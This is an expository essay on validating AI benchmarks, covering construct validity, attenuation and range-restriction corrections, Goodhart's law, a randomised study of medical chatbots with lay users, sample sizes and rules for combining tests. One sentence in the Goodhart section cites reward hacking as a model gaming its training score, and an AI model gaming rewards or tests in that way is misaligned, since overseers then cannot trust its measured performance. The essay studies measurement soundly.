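*Measuring what Matters* (2025), the review of 445 AI benchmarks, found widespread gaps in construct validity, so a reasonable first suspicion is that a test doesn't measure what its name suggests. Comparing it with other tests provides evidence. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of MATH and FrontierMath. If both measure mathematical skill, a model that is above average on one should be above average on the other, and the two should agree more with each other than with tests of unrelated skills.

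The commonsense benchmarks do badly on the second requirement. Gevers and Daelemans found that BLiMP, a grammar test, predicted accuracy on TimeDial, the task about time expressions, but none of the commonsense benchmarks had a positive correlation with TimeDial that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Freiesleben and Zezulka distinguish tests that leave out part of the quality they are meant to measure from tests that also measure something irrelevant. If a test leaves something out, adding the missing part should improve prediction. This happened with reward models, where accuracy combined with reward variance predicted training results better than accuracy alone, though in only six cases.

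If a feature of a test may be distorting its scores, researchers can change that feature and keep the content. Jung and colleagues suspect both the fixed answer options of their questionnaires and the models' guardrails. They could test this by having the models answer the same questions in free text. If the answers then matched the models' behaviour, the format was the cause. If they still didn't match, the guardrails would be the more likely cause.

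### A badly measured outcome

Random errors in an outcome weaken a correlation, but errors related to the score can reverse it. For example, Ledesma and colleagues estimate that by the end of 2021, high-income countries had reported about 28% of their pandemic infections and sub-Saharan Africa 0.45%. If infection rates had been equal, the high-income countries would have reported about 60 times as many cases per person. The gap in reporting deaths was about eightfold, so reported cases are even worse than reported deaths for testing a preparedness index. When the researchers used estimated infections instead and allowed for income, a 10% higher preparedness score was associated with 13.5% fewer infections in the first 100 days.

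Testing the same score against an outcome whose errors have a different source can reveal this problem. The count of deaths from all causes, for example, doesn't depend on testing for the virus. Jang and colleagues subtracted official COVID-19 deaths from all deaths in 2020 and 2021. The remainder was close to the normal number of deaths in advanced economies, but about 10% above normal in the median emerging economy.

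Those extra deaths could be missed COVID-19 cases or people who couldn't get care for other illnesses. Markovic and colleagues favour the first explanation for the unexplained deaths in their own data, which covered only a few months. They consider that too short for postponed check-ups to cause many deaths. And if overloaded hospitals had been the reason, countries with more cases should have had more unexplained deaths, but case counts were not a relevant predictor. The timing argument doesn't apply to the two years Jang and colleagues studied, so some of that 10% may well be deaths from other illnesses.

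An outcome can also depend on facts that nobody recorded. After the Fragile Families Challenge, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the children and their families, concentrating on teenagers whose grades the models had predicted badly. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, they found three sources of error:

- The survey had recorded some facts wrongly or too coarsely.
- It had missed others, such as one girl's strong social network outside her immediate family.
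- Some important events happened after the survey.

Better questions could fix the first two, but no survey can record an event that hasn't happened yet.

### Unreliable measures

Random error in the test, the outcome or both produces *attenuation*, a weakening of the correlation by a predictable amount:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the outcome)

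If two measures have a true correlation of 0.6 and each has a reliability of 0.5, their observed correlation is 0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.5), or 0.30. A reliability of 0.5 means that half the variance in a measure is error, which makes its standard deviation √2 times what it would be without error. Random errors don't change the covariance of the two measures, but the correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, so it is halved.

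If unreliability is the cause, longer tests should raise the correlation. Making a test with a reliability of 0.5 four times as long raises its reliability to 0.8, provided the new questions are as good as the old ones. Doing this to both measures would raise the observed correlation from 0.30 to 0.48. If the correlation doesn't rise, something else is the cause. Unreliability also can't explain a dependable negative correlation, because it only moves correlations towards zero.

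Repeating a test in the same set-up can make it look more reliable than it is. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts models' missing benchmark scores from their known ones, using results published by developers and outside testers. These results may come from different prompts, amounts of reasoning, AI judges and benchmark versions. Rerunning one version with one prompt reveals none of that variation, although it affects any comparison of published scores.

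Rankings can be unstable even within a single, carefully designed evaluation. When researchers resampled the evaluation data from the Fragile Families Challenge, the best model for predicting school grades changed more than half the time.

### A narrow range of scores

Range restriction has a formula too. If r is the correlation among all cases, and u is the standard deviation of the scores in the narrower group divided by that in the full group, then

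correlation in the narrower group = u·r / √(1 − r² + u²·r²)

With r = 0.7 and u = 0.3, this is 0.21/√0.554, or about 0.28. The score accounts for r² of the variance in the outcome, and that part shrinks when the scores become more alike. The other 1 − r² comes from other causes and doesn't shrink, so it makes up a larger share of the remaining variance.

A u of 0.3 requires severe selection. If scores follow a bell curve, keeping only the top half gives a u of 0.6 and a correlation of about 0.51, and u falls to 0.3 only when roughly the top 1% are kept. A buyer who compares only the few best models on the market could be selecting that narrowly.

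Researchers can recognise range restriction by the slope, the change in outcome for each extra point of score. If the relationship is a straight line, selecting cases by score lowers the correlation but leaves the slope about the same. If the test doesn't predict the outcome, the slope is near zero in both the full set of cases and the selected set. Removing the three weakest reward models reversed the correlation. Range restriction alone would have moved it towards zero without changing its sign, so something else must have contributed, most likely the mismatched reward models.

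Close scores become a problem when the gaps between models are no bigger than the errors in the scores. Small gaps don't necessarily matter otherwise, since dividing every score by ten would shrink them without changing any correlation. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when it no longer separates the models of interest well, which can happen far below the maximum score.

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 language models that judge other models' answers. Their agreement scores spanned 13.5 percentage points on the MT-Bench benchmark and 60.4 on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and 19th on JudgeBench. The paper attributes such shifts partly to the small gaps between scores on MT-Bench and partly to a difference in content, since MT-Bench is about people's preferences and JudgeBench is about objectively correct answers. If Llama stayed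 near fifth place when MT-Bench was repeated with new questions, the difference in content would be the better explanation.

### Inputs and groups that hide a relationship

If a composite's inputs dilute or cancel one another, some of them should predict the outcome better alone than the composite does. Researchers can check this only if the builders publish the component scores. They should also confirm the result on new cases, because the best of many components usually ranks first partly by luck. The same check applies to questionnaires such as the sexism inventory, which has 11 statements on hostile sexism and 11 on benevolent sexism. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that relying on total scores isn't ideal.

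Differences between groups of cases can also hide a relationship or reverse it. Suppose six countries have these preparedness scores and deaths per 100,000 people:

| | Scores | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Three countries with young populations | 30, 40, 50 | 30, 20, 10 |
| Three countries with old populations | 60, 70, 80 | 90, 80, 70 |

Within each group, countries with higher scores have fewer deaths (a correlation of −1). Across all six countries, the correlation is +0.72, because the countries with old populations have both higher scores and more deaths.

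Comparing cases within groups reveals this pattern, but the choice of groups matters. Grouping by age is fairly safe because preparedness has little effect on how old a population is. Grouping by income is harder to interpret. Rich countries can afford better laboratories and hospitals, so comparing only countries with similar incomes may remove part of the benefit the index is supposed to measure. Jang and colleagues' study may have this problem because it uses economic development as a stand-in for institutions, resources and health systems together.

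### Scores that became targets

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made a similar point about monetary policy in 1975. Chasing a score does harm when there are easier ways to raise it than improving the outcome, such as training a model on questions like those in the test. Reward hacking is an example of this within a single training run.

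Suppose a benchmark's scores have a correlation of 0.7 with model quality. Developers then tune their models to the benchmark by different amounts, which produces gains unrelated to quality. If the gains vary as much as the original scores did, the correlation falls to 0.7/√2, or about 0.49. If every score rose by the same amount, the correlation would stay at 0.7, although every score would be too high. If the developers of the weakest models tuned them the most, the correlation could become negative.

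A new set of questions, written by the same rules, can show whether this has happened. Models did worse on the recreated ImageNet. If this was because researchers had tuned them to the old images, the newest models should have dropped the most, since their designers had seen the most earlier results. But Freiesleben and Zezulka report that the gap was smaller for newer, more accurate models, so the researchers who recreated the test attributed the drop to subtle differences between the two sets of images.

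Timing can also help show whether Goodhart's law explains a failure. The Global Health Security Index came out only a few months before the pandemic, so governments had almost no time to try to raise their scores, and Goodhart's law can't explain much of that edition's failure. It is a more plausible explanation for the failure of the original RewardBench, because some developers seem to have tuned their reward models to that benchmark.

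### When to correct a correlation

Both formulas also work in reverse. Dividing an observed correlation of 0.30 by √(0.5 × 0.5) gives 0.60, an estimate of the correlation between perfectly reliable measures. This estimate is a legitimate answer to a theoretical question, such as whether common sense and an understanding of sarcasm are related. But as Freiesleben and Zezulka stress, interpreting a score is different from using it to make a decision. A buyer has to choose a model by its observed score, errors included, and correcting the correlation doesn't make that score predict any better.

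The buyer can, however, correct for errors in the outcome, because the buyer wants a model that is good, not one that scored well by chance on the study's measure of quality. Correcting for these errors alone gives 0.30/√0.5, or 0.42, which is the best estimate of how useful the score is in practice.

Whether to correct for range restriction depends on which models the decision covers. A developer that releases only models with good safety scores needs the corrected figure to judge how well the test screens all its models, while a customer choosing among the released models needs the uncorrected one. The correction is partly a guess, because it assumes that the relationship between score and outcome stays linear for the unreleased models, which nobody has observed in use, and that the developer chose which models to release by score alone.

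Correcting a correlation for unreliability doesn't add evidence. With 23 models, an observed correlation of 0.30 has a 95% interval from −0.13 to 0.63. Dividing by 0.5 gives a corrected correlation of 0.60 with an interval from −0.26 to 1.27, the top of which is impossible because a correlation can't exceed 1. Both intervals include zero, so the result is indistinguishable from zero with or without the correction. Analysts can also make a useless test look good by assuming very low reliabilities. If they assume both are 0.2, a correlation of 0.1 becomes 0.5. They should use measured reliabilities and report the observed correlation next to the corrected one.

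### Uninformative, or not yet shown to be informative

Reynolds recommends classifying each claim based on a benchmark as supported, defeated by specific evidence, or unresolved because the evidence is missing or imprecise. A test has been shown to be uninformative for a purpose only if the evidence rules out every correlation large enough to be useful.

Suppose a questionnaire is worth using only if its correlation with behaviour is at least 0.3. For an observed correlation of −0.4 among 16 models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.75 to 0.12. The interval includes zero, so the result isn't statistically significant, but it excludes 0.3. A moderate negative correlation would therefore be fairly good evidence against using the questionnaire, though the interval is somewhat too narrow because many of the models are related. An observed correlation of 0.1, which some of the moral values may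 have had, wouldn't show whether the questionnaire is worth using.

The other cases also divide by purpose:

- **Supported:** Commonsense benchmarks predict results on False Beliefs and TRIP, and reward-model benchmarks predict success at picking answers.
- **Defeated:** Choosing the highest-scoring reward model did not give the best training results in the experiment with 17 reward models. The safety prompts on extremism could not detect any change.
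- **Unresolved:** Commonsense benchmarks may or may not measure anything beyond general ability, and Gevers and Daelemans say themselves that they had too few models to tell. The preparedness index may still predict deaths among countries with similar incomes. The safety prompts as a whole were right about 7 of 13 changes, which is compatible with a long-run success rate anywhere from about 29% to 77%. For intelligence indices, nobody has yet collected a suitable outcome.

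An unresolved claim justifies neither discarding a test nor relying on it. Reynolds mentions companies that claimed in their advertising that the design of their AI legal research tools eliminated hallucinations. When researchers later tested such tools, they found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

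## Choosing and validating a set of AI evaluations

An evaluation belongs in a battery if its score improves a decision. Checking this requires outcomes as well as scores, and most benchmark builders never collect outcomes. A full validation has eight steps:

1. Name the decision.
2. Name the outcome and how to measure it.
3. Pick candidate tests and write down a reason for each.
4. Collect outcomes for as many unrelated models as possible.
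5. Compare each test alone, an equal-weight sum and fitted weights, using model families left out of the fit.
6. Keep a test only if it adds to the rest or guards against a severe failure.
7. Publish the results with intervals.
8. Repeat for each generation of models.

### The decision and the outcome

Suppose a health service wants to offer a chatbot that tells patients whether to stay at home, see a doctor or go to hospital. To choose among five models, the service needs scores that rank them correctly. To decide whether to offer a chatbot at all, it needs the chatbot's actual error rate and the error rate of patients who search the web as they do now. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) recommends first deciding whether a claim is about a criterion or a construct, then stating it explicitly. "This model is good at medicine" is a claim about a construct, which the service can't easily check.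 "Patients who use this model choose the right level of care more often" is a claim about a criterion.

The main outcome could be the share of patients who choose the right level of care, as judged two weeks later by doctors who don't know which model the patient used. The share of emergencies in which the patient stayed at home should be a separate outcome, because such cases are rare and much more serious.

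Patient satisfaction would be easier to collect but could mislead. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which health workers used a language model to help decide which patients to test for conditions such as malaria. The workers rethought their diagnoses and preferred the notes written with the model's help, but they got no better at testing the patients who needed it.

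Reynolds suggests comparing studies on five points before combining their conclusions: the object tested, the population, the conditions, the outcome and the period. A medical exam benchmark tests a model alone on questions written by experts, while a health service's app serves worried people who describe their own symptoms. Both involve "medical advice", but they differ on almost all five points.

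### The step that medical benchmarks skip

Medical benchmarks usually measure whether a model gives the right answer, not whether a patient who consults it reaches the right answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured both in a randomised study of 1,298 adults in the UK, recruited in 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant medical conditions.

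The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home. Participants read a scenario as if they were the patient, then chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Each group produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

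| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did about as well at choosing the course of action, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

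Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important details. When a model named a relevant condition, participants often didn't include it in their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and the conditions participants chose were not much more likely to be right.

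Raman and colleagues used the study's data to divide the drop from 95% to 34% into three steps. Accuracy fell to 83% when patients rather than doctors wrote the questions, and to 64% when the question became a conversation. They attribute the last 30 points to the participants' decisions. The sizes of the first two steps depend on their order, and the 30 points are the remainder, so they may include other causes. A better benchmark could reproduce the first two steps, but measuring the third requires observing what people do.

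A benchmark can still be useful for choosing a model despite a large drop in accuracy if the models' rankings stay stable, as they did with ImageNet. Bean and colleagues therefore also compared results scenario by scenario. They picked 236 questions on the relevant conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. Scores on these questions were largely uncorrelated with participants' results. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on a scenario's exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right.

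The researchers then replaced the participants with language models playing patients. The simulated patients did better than real ones, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. They were also too uniform. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did. Their results only weakly predicted which actions real participants would choose, and did not predict which conditions they would name.

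These comparisons show that neither method could identify the scenarios in which patients would make mistakes. They can't show whether the methods rank models correctly, because the study included only three. Participants were healthy people imagining an illness, so their answers are themselves a proxy for what patients do. Real fear could make people more or less careful.

### Candidate tests and a reason for each

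Writing down in advance why a test should predict the outcome makes it harder to invent a reason afterwards. It also helps to write down how the test could mislead. For the health service, the list might look like this:

| Test | Why it might predict good decisions | How it might mislead |
|---|---|---|
| General ability index | Capable models do better at most things, and the scores are free | It includes few conversations with laypeople |
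| Medical exam questions | Good advice requires medical knowledge | The questions supply every relevant fact |
| Simulated patients | The model has to ask about missing symptoms | Real patients are less consistent |
| Reworded symptoms | Patients describe the same illness differently | A model can be consistently wrong |
| Emergencies | Missing one could kill a patient | A model that sends everyone to hospital gets full marks |

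The last test therefore needs some harmless complaints mixed in with the emergencies.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) asks evaluators to document whether each benchmark measures the quality of interest directly, is conceptually related to it, or predicts a later outcome. It also advises them to read some of the questions, which is important because a benchmark's name is a poor guide to its contents. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that searches more than 20 collections of benchmarks for questions relevant to a described use. The tool found far fewer examples for "programming in Go" than for "programming in Python", so a high score for "programming" may mostly reflect performance in Python. On questions about Hinduism, some of the models that did best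 on a multiple-choice test ranked near the bottom on related items from HellaSwag. A health service whose patients include children should similarly check how many of a benchmark's questions are about children.

Evaluators should also test the product that patients will use. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) used 401 questions from two safety and bias benchmarks to compare the same OpenAI model on the ChatGPT website and through the programming interface that most evaluators use. Accuracy differed by only 2 to 3 percentage points between the two, but turning on web search lowered accuracy by up to 8 points and, on one benchmark, reversed which of the two did better. When the researchers repeated each question three times under the same conditions, the answers disagreed for up to 21% of the questions.

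### Comparing the tests

Once the service has scores and outcomes for a set of models, it can leave out one model family at a time and check its predictions on that family, as Gevers and Daelemans did. Each time, it has to use only the other families to choose both the tests and the weights. If it first picks the tests that work best on all the models, the left-out family has already influenced the choice, and the results will look too good.

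In a made-up example, a general ability index and a medical exam each correlate at 0.40 with patients' decisions, and a test with simulated patients correlates at 0.50. The index and the exam correlate at 0.90 with each other and at 0.40 with the simulated-patient test. When standardized scores are added with equal weight, the correlation between their sum and patients' decisions is the total of the tests' own correlations with those decisions, divided by the standard deviation of the sum. For all three tests, that is 1.3/√6.4, or 0.51.

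| Score | Correlation with patients' decisions |
|---|---|
| General index alone | 0.40 |
| Medical exam alone | 0.40 |
| Simulated patients alone | 0.50 |
| Equal-weight sum of all three | 0.51 |
| Equal-weight sum without the exam | 0.54 |
| Weights fitted to 30 models, all three tests | about 0.51 |
| Weights fitted to 30 models, without the exam | about 0.52 |
| Best possible weights, all three tests | 0.55 |

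The figures for fitted weights were calculated for new models, assuming that all models are unrelated. The exam predicts as well as the general index, but adding it to an equal-weight sum of the other two measures makes prediction slightly worse, because general ability is then counted twice. Even with the best possible weights, adding the exam raises the correlation by only 0.003.

Thirty models are too few to detect these differences, since the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.54 would run from 0.22 to 0.75. But the service can estimate the correlation of 0.90 between the exam and the index without outcome data, so it can use every model with published scores. A test that nearly duplicates a cheaper one is unlikely to add much, and the service can drop it unless the outcome data give a reason to keep it.

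The service should also choose its fitting method before it sees the results, because in Zhu's study of leaderboard scores, extra factors seemed worth including under some methods but not others.

Confidence intervals need to account for the full range of cases that the decision affects. Bean and colleagues had 600 responses per group, which gives a margin of about ±4 percentage points on the share of right choices in their ten scenarios. But patients will have illnesses outside those scenarios. If accuracy varied between scenarios with a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin for medical problems in general would be about ±18 points, and recruiting more participants for the same ten scenarios would hardly reduce it.

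The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has published a report on statistical models for AI evaluation, announced in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. According to Executive Gov, the report highlights generalised linear mixed models, which can quantify uncertainty more precisely than simpler methods if evaluators specify them correctly.

### How many models

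The number of models needed to detect a correlation depends on its true size, r. For an 80% chance of a result that is significant at the 5% level, it is approximately

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / artanh(r))² + 3

where artanh(r) is ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)). This transformation gives a correlation a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) whatever its size. The 1.96 is the threshold for significance, in standard errors, and the extra 0.84 puts the true value far enough above it to pass 80% of the time.

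| True correlation | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unrelated models needed** | 194 | 85 | 47 | 29 | 14 |

Most of the AI studies discussed so far had between 9 and 35 cases, so they could reliably detect only fairly strong relationships. Estimating the size of a correlation precisely takes more cases than detecting it. With 29 models and an observed correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 0.73.

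Showing that a test predicts an outcome better than a general index alone takes more models than showing that it predicts the outcome at all. Suppose a test correlates at 0.55 with the outcome, a general index correlates at 0.50 with it, and the test and index correlate at 0.80 with each other. About 24 models are enough to show that the test predicts the outcome. But the test's partial correlation with the outcome, controlling for the index, is only 0.29, and detecting that takes about 93 models.

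Related models count for less because they repeat much of the same information. If n models come from families of m models each, the effective number is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1) × c₁ × c₂)

where c₁ is the correlation between two members of a family on the test and c₂ is their correlation on the outcome. With 30 models in six families of five, and both correlations at 0.7, the effective number is 30/2.96, or about 10. Ten unrelated models are enough to detect only a correlation of about 0.8. Doubling the size of each family would raise the effective number from 10 to 11, while adding six new families of five would raise it to 20. A validation study should therefore spend its money on new developers before it adds more sizes of the same model.

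### With fewer models

Few health services could run user studies on 29 unrelated chatbots. One alternative is to collect outcomes for each medical problem. A study of three models and 200 problems can't validate a ranking of models, but it can show whether a test predicts which problems patients get wrong. If a test correctly predicts that patients with chest pain will often make bad decisions after using any of the models, the service can send those patients straight to a nurse.

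Another option is to skip the benchmark and compare the models in an experiment. If 600 patients use model A, 600 use model B, and about 43% choose the right level of care, the service has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 8 percentage points. Reynolds points out that a local study like this bypasses a benchmark instead of confirming it. That is enough for someone choosing only between A and B, but the result won't help them evaluate model C.

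An experiment can also test changes to a single model. The service could tell one version of its chatbot to ask three questions before it gives advice, and see whether this improves both the results with simulated patients and the decisions of real ones. If several such changes raise or lower both together, the simulation is probably useful for improving that chatbot, though it might still be poor at comparing chatbots from different companies.

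Releasing a service in stages lets evaluators observe outcomes while limiting harm. *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) proposes four stages of evaluation. Evaluators list the benchmark's assumptions and compare them with the planned use, collect some real conversations, test the model on those, and only then study what patients do. After launch, the service could continue in stages, with a nurse checking every piece of advice at first and later only a sample.

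The number of cases in each stage limits what it can show about severe failures. If none of n independent cases contains a severe failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. A thousand conversations without a severe failure are therefore compatible with a rate of 3 in 1,000, which would be far too high if the failures were missed heart attacks. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 conversations without a severe failure.

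### When not to average

Bean and colleagues found two participants who sent the same model very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. The model told one to seek emergency care. It told the other to lie down in a dark room, an error that an excellent record on coughs and sprained ankles doesn't make up for.

Averaging test scores assumes that a gain on one test compensates for a loss on another. This is reasonable only when it does, as it might for politeness and speed. A chatbot that scores 95, 95, 95 and 40 on four tests has a higher average than one that scores 80 on all four, but if the 40 is for recognising emergencies, a service choosing between them should prefer the second.

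An alternative to summing the scores is to act on the worst one, for example by rejecting any model that fails any test. This catches isolated faults much better, but it produces more false alarms because each added test gives a safe model another chance to fail by bad luck. If ten independent tests each wrongly fail 5% of safe models, about 40% of safe models will fail at least one.

The table compares the rules for ten tests whose measurement errors are independent and follow a bell curve. A model with "one severe fault" is 3 standard errors worse than a safe model on one test. A model with "many small faults" is half a standard error worse on all ten.

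| Rule | Safe models rejected | One severe fault caught | Many small faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the ten scores | 5% | 24% | 47% |
| Worst score, stricter cut-off | 5% | 68% | 18% |
| Worst score, 5% cut-off on each test | 40% | 94% | 74% |
| The same, but confirmed on new questions | 2% | 84% | 15% |

At the same rate of false alarms, the worst score is almost three times as good as the sum at catching a severe fault but less than half as good at catching many small faults. The last rule rejects a model only if it fails a test and then fails a fresh version of the same test. Retesting works well here because the safe models failed by chance. It wouldn't help if a test's questions were systematically unfair to some models, since the new questions would be unfair too.

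A sensible battery uses both kinds of rule. The health service could set a minimum score on the emergency test, retest any chatbot that falls below it, and rank those that pass by an equal-weight sum of the remaining tests. The emergency test should stay even if it adds nothing to the prediction of average decisions, because it is meant to predict a different outcome. The minimum score should depend on how bad each kind of error would be. Rejecting a safe chatbot wastes some of the service's time and money if four others are available, but it greatly harms patients if that chatbot is the only one available in their language.

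Repeated runs also matter for severe failures. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes two agents that have the same accuracy, but one always fails the same tasks and the other fails different tasks each time. An operator can avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails, but can't predict which tasks the second will fail. The Princeton researchers tested 14 models, running each task five times to tell such agents apart, and recommend reporting the worst outcomes and the spread of severity alongside the average.

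### Current practice and official guidance

Few benchmark builders do most of this. *Measuring what Matters*, led by Andrew Bean, who also led the randomised study, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. Twenty-nine experts read papers from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences and recorded how each benchmark's builders defined, measured and justified what they were testing.

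| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Offered evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared it with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compared it with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Reported uncertainty or statistical tests | 16.0% |

The 53.4% is a generous count because it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. These figures are approximate, since reviewers who read the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

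In January 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, released draft guidance, NIST AI 800-2, and asked for comments by the end of March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains that the draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. According to Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (2026), CAISI wants evaluators to document what they are measuring and how they will use the results, state whether each benchmark measures its target directly or by proxy, and report confidence intervals or standard errors. The draft also notes that automated benchmarks work less well when a person is part of the task, as it is for the health service.

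In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the US, the UK, the EU, Japan and Kenya, published similar advice for outside evaluators. The network advises them to check that a benchmark has enough questions, that the best models don't all score near the top, and that automated grading agrees with human judgement on a sample. It warns that evaluators who prefer automation can end up favouring whatever a machine can easily score. It also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evidence that model evaluations have external validity, meaning that their results hold outside the test.

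The advice is sound, but it mainly covers how to choose and run tests. The Network's document excludes the interpretation of results and studies of how much AI helps people, so an evaluator could follow all of it without collecting any data on outcomes. CAISI acknowledges this gap. Its *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, by Keller, Steed and Bergman, lists two of the field's open questions as how well evaluations before release predict functionality, risk and impact afterwards, and how to combine the results of different evaluations.

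A further draft from August, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), comes closer to the full procedure. It describes a four-stage method for assessing the real-world impact of AI systems, starting from an organisation's own objectives. Corporate Compliance Insights interprets it as an attempt to keep evaluation from becoming a box-ticking exercise. Comments on the draft closed on 6 October 2026, so it is too early to say whether organisations will use it that way.

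### Outcomes that arrive too late

The main objection to validation is that models change faster than outcome data can be collected. The randomised study seems to illustrate this. It appeared almost 16 months after its last participant finished, and by then all three models were out of date. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether newer models' higher benchmark scores will lead to better results with users.

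But collecting the outcomes took less than eight weeks. Analysis, peer review and publication took the rest of the time, and a health service that only needs an answer for itself can skip most of that. Collecting the outcomes wasn't very expensive either. The researchers paid participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 for the final sample, not counting staff, software and the doctors' time.

The service can also use scores before it has outcomes for the newest model, provided the relationship between scores and outcomes lasts from one generation to the next. To test this, it can fit the relationship on last year's models, publish a forecast for each new model before release, and check the forecasts as outcomes become available. If the forecasts are accurate for two or three generations, there is some reason to trust the next one; otherwise, the battery needs replacing. OpenAI's forecasts from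 replayed conversations show that developers can make this kind of check within a release cycle, at least for common behaviours.

Skipping validation doesn't avoid the delay. The service still has to choose a chatbot, and urgency doesn't make an unchecked score more informative.

The objection is strongest for harms that are slow or rare. If a chatbot reassures someone with an early symptom of cancer, the consequences may not show up for a year. The service could use an earlier measure, such as whether patients with warning symptoms see a doctor within two weeks, but it would need evidence that this measure predicts the later harm. Until it has that evidence, it can restrict the chatbot to complaints for which a wrong answer does little damage and is easy to correct.
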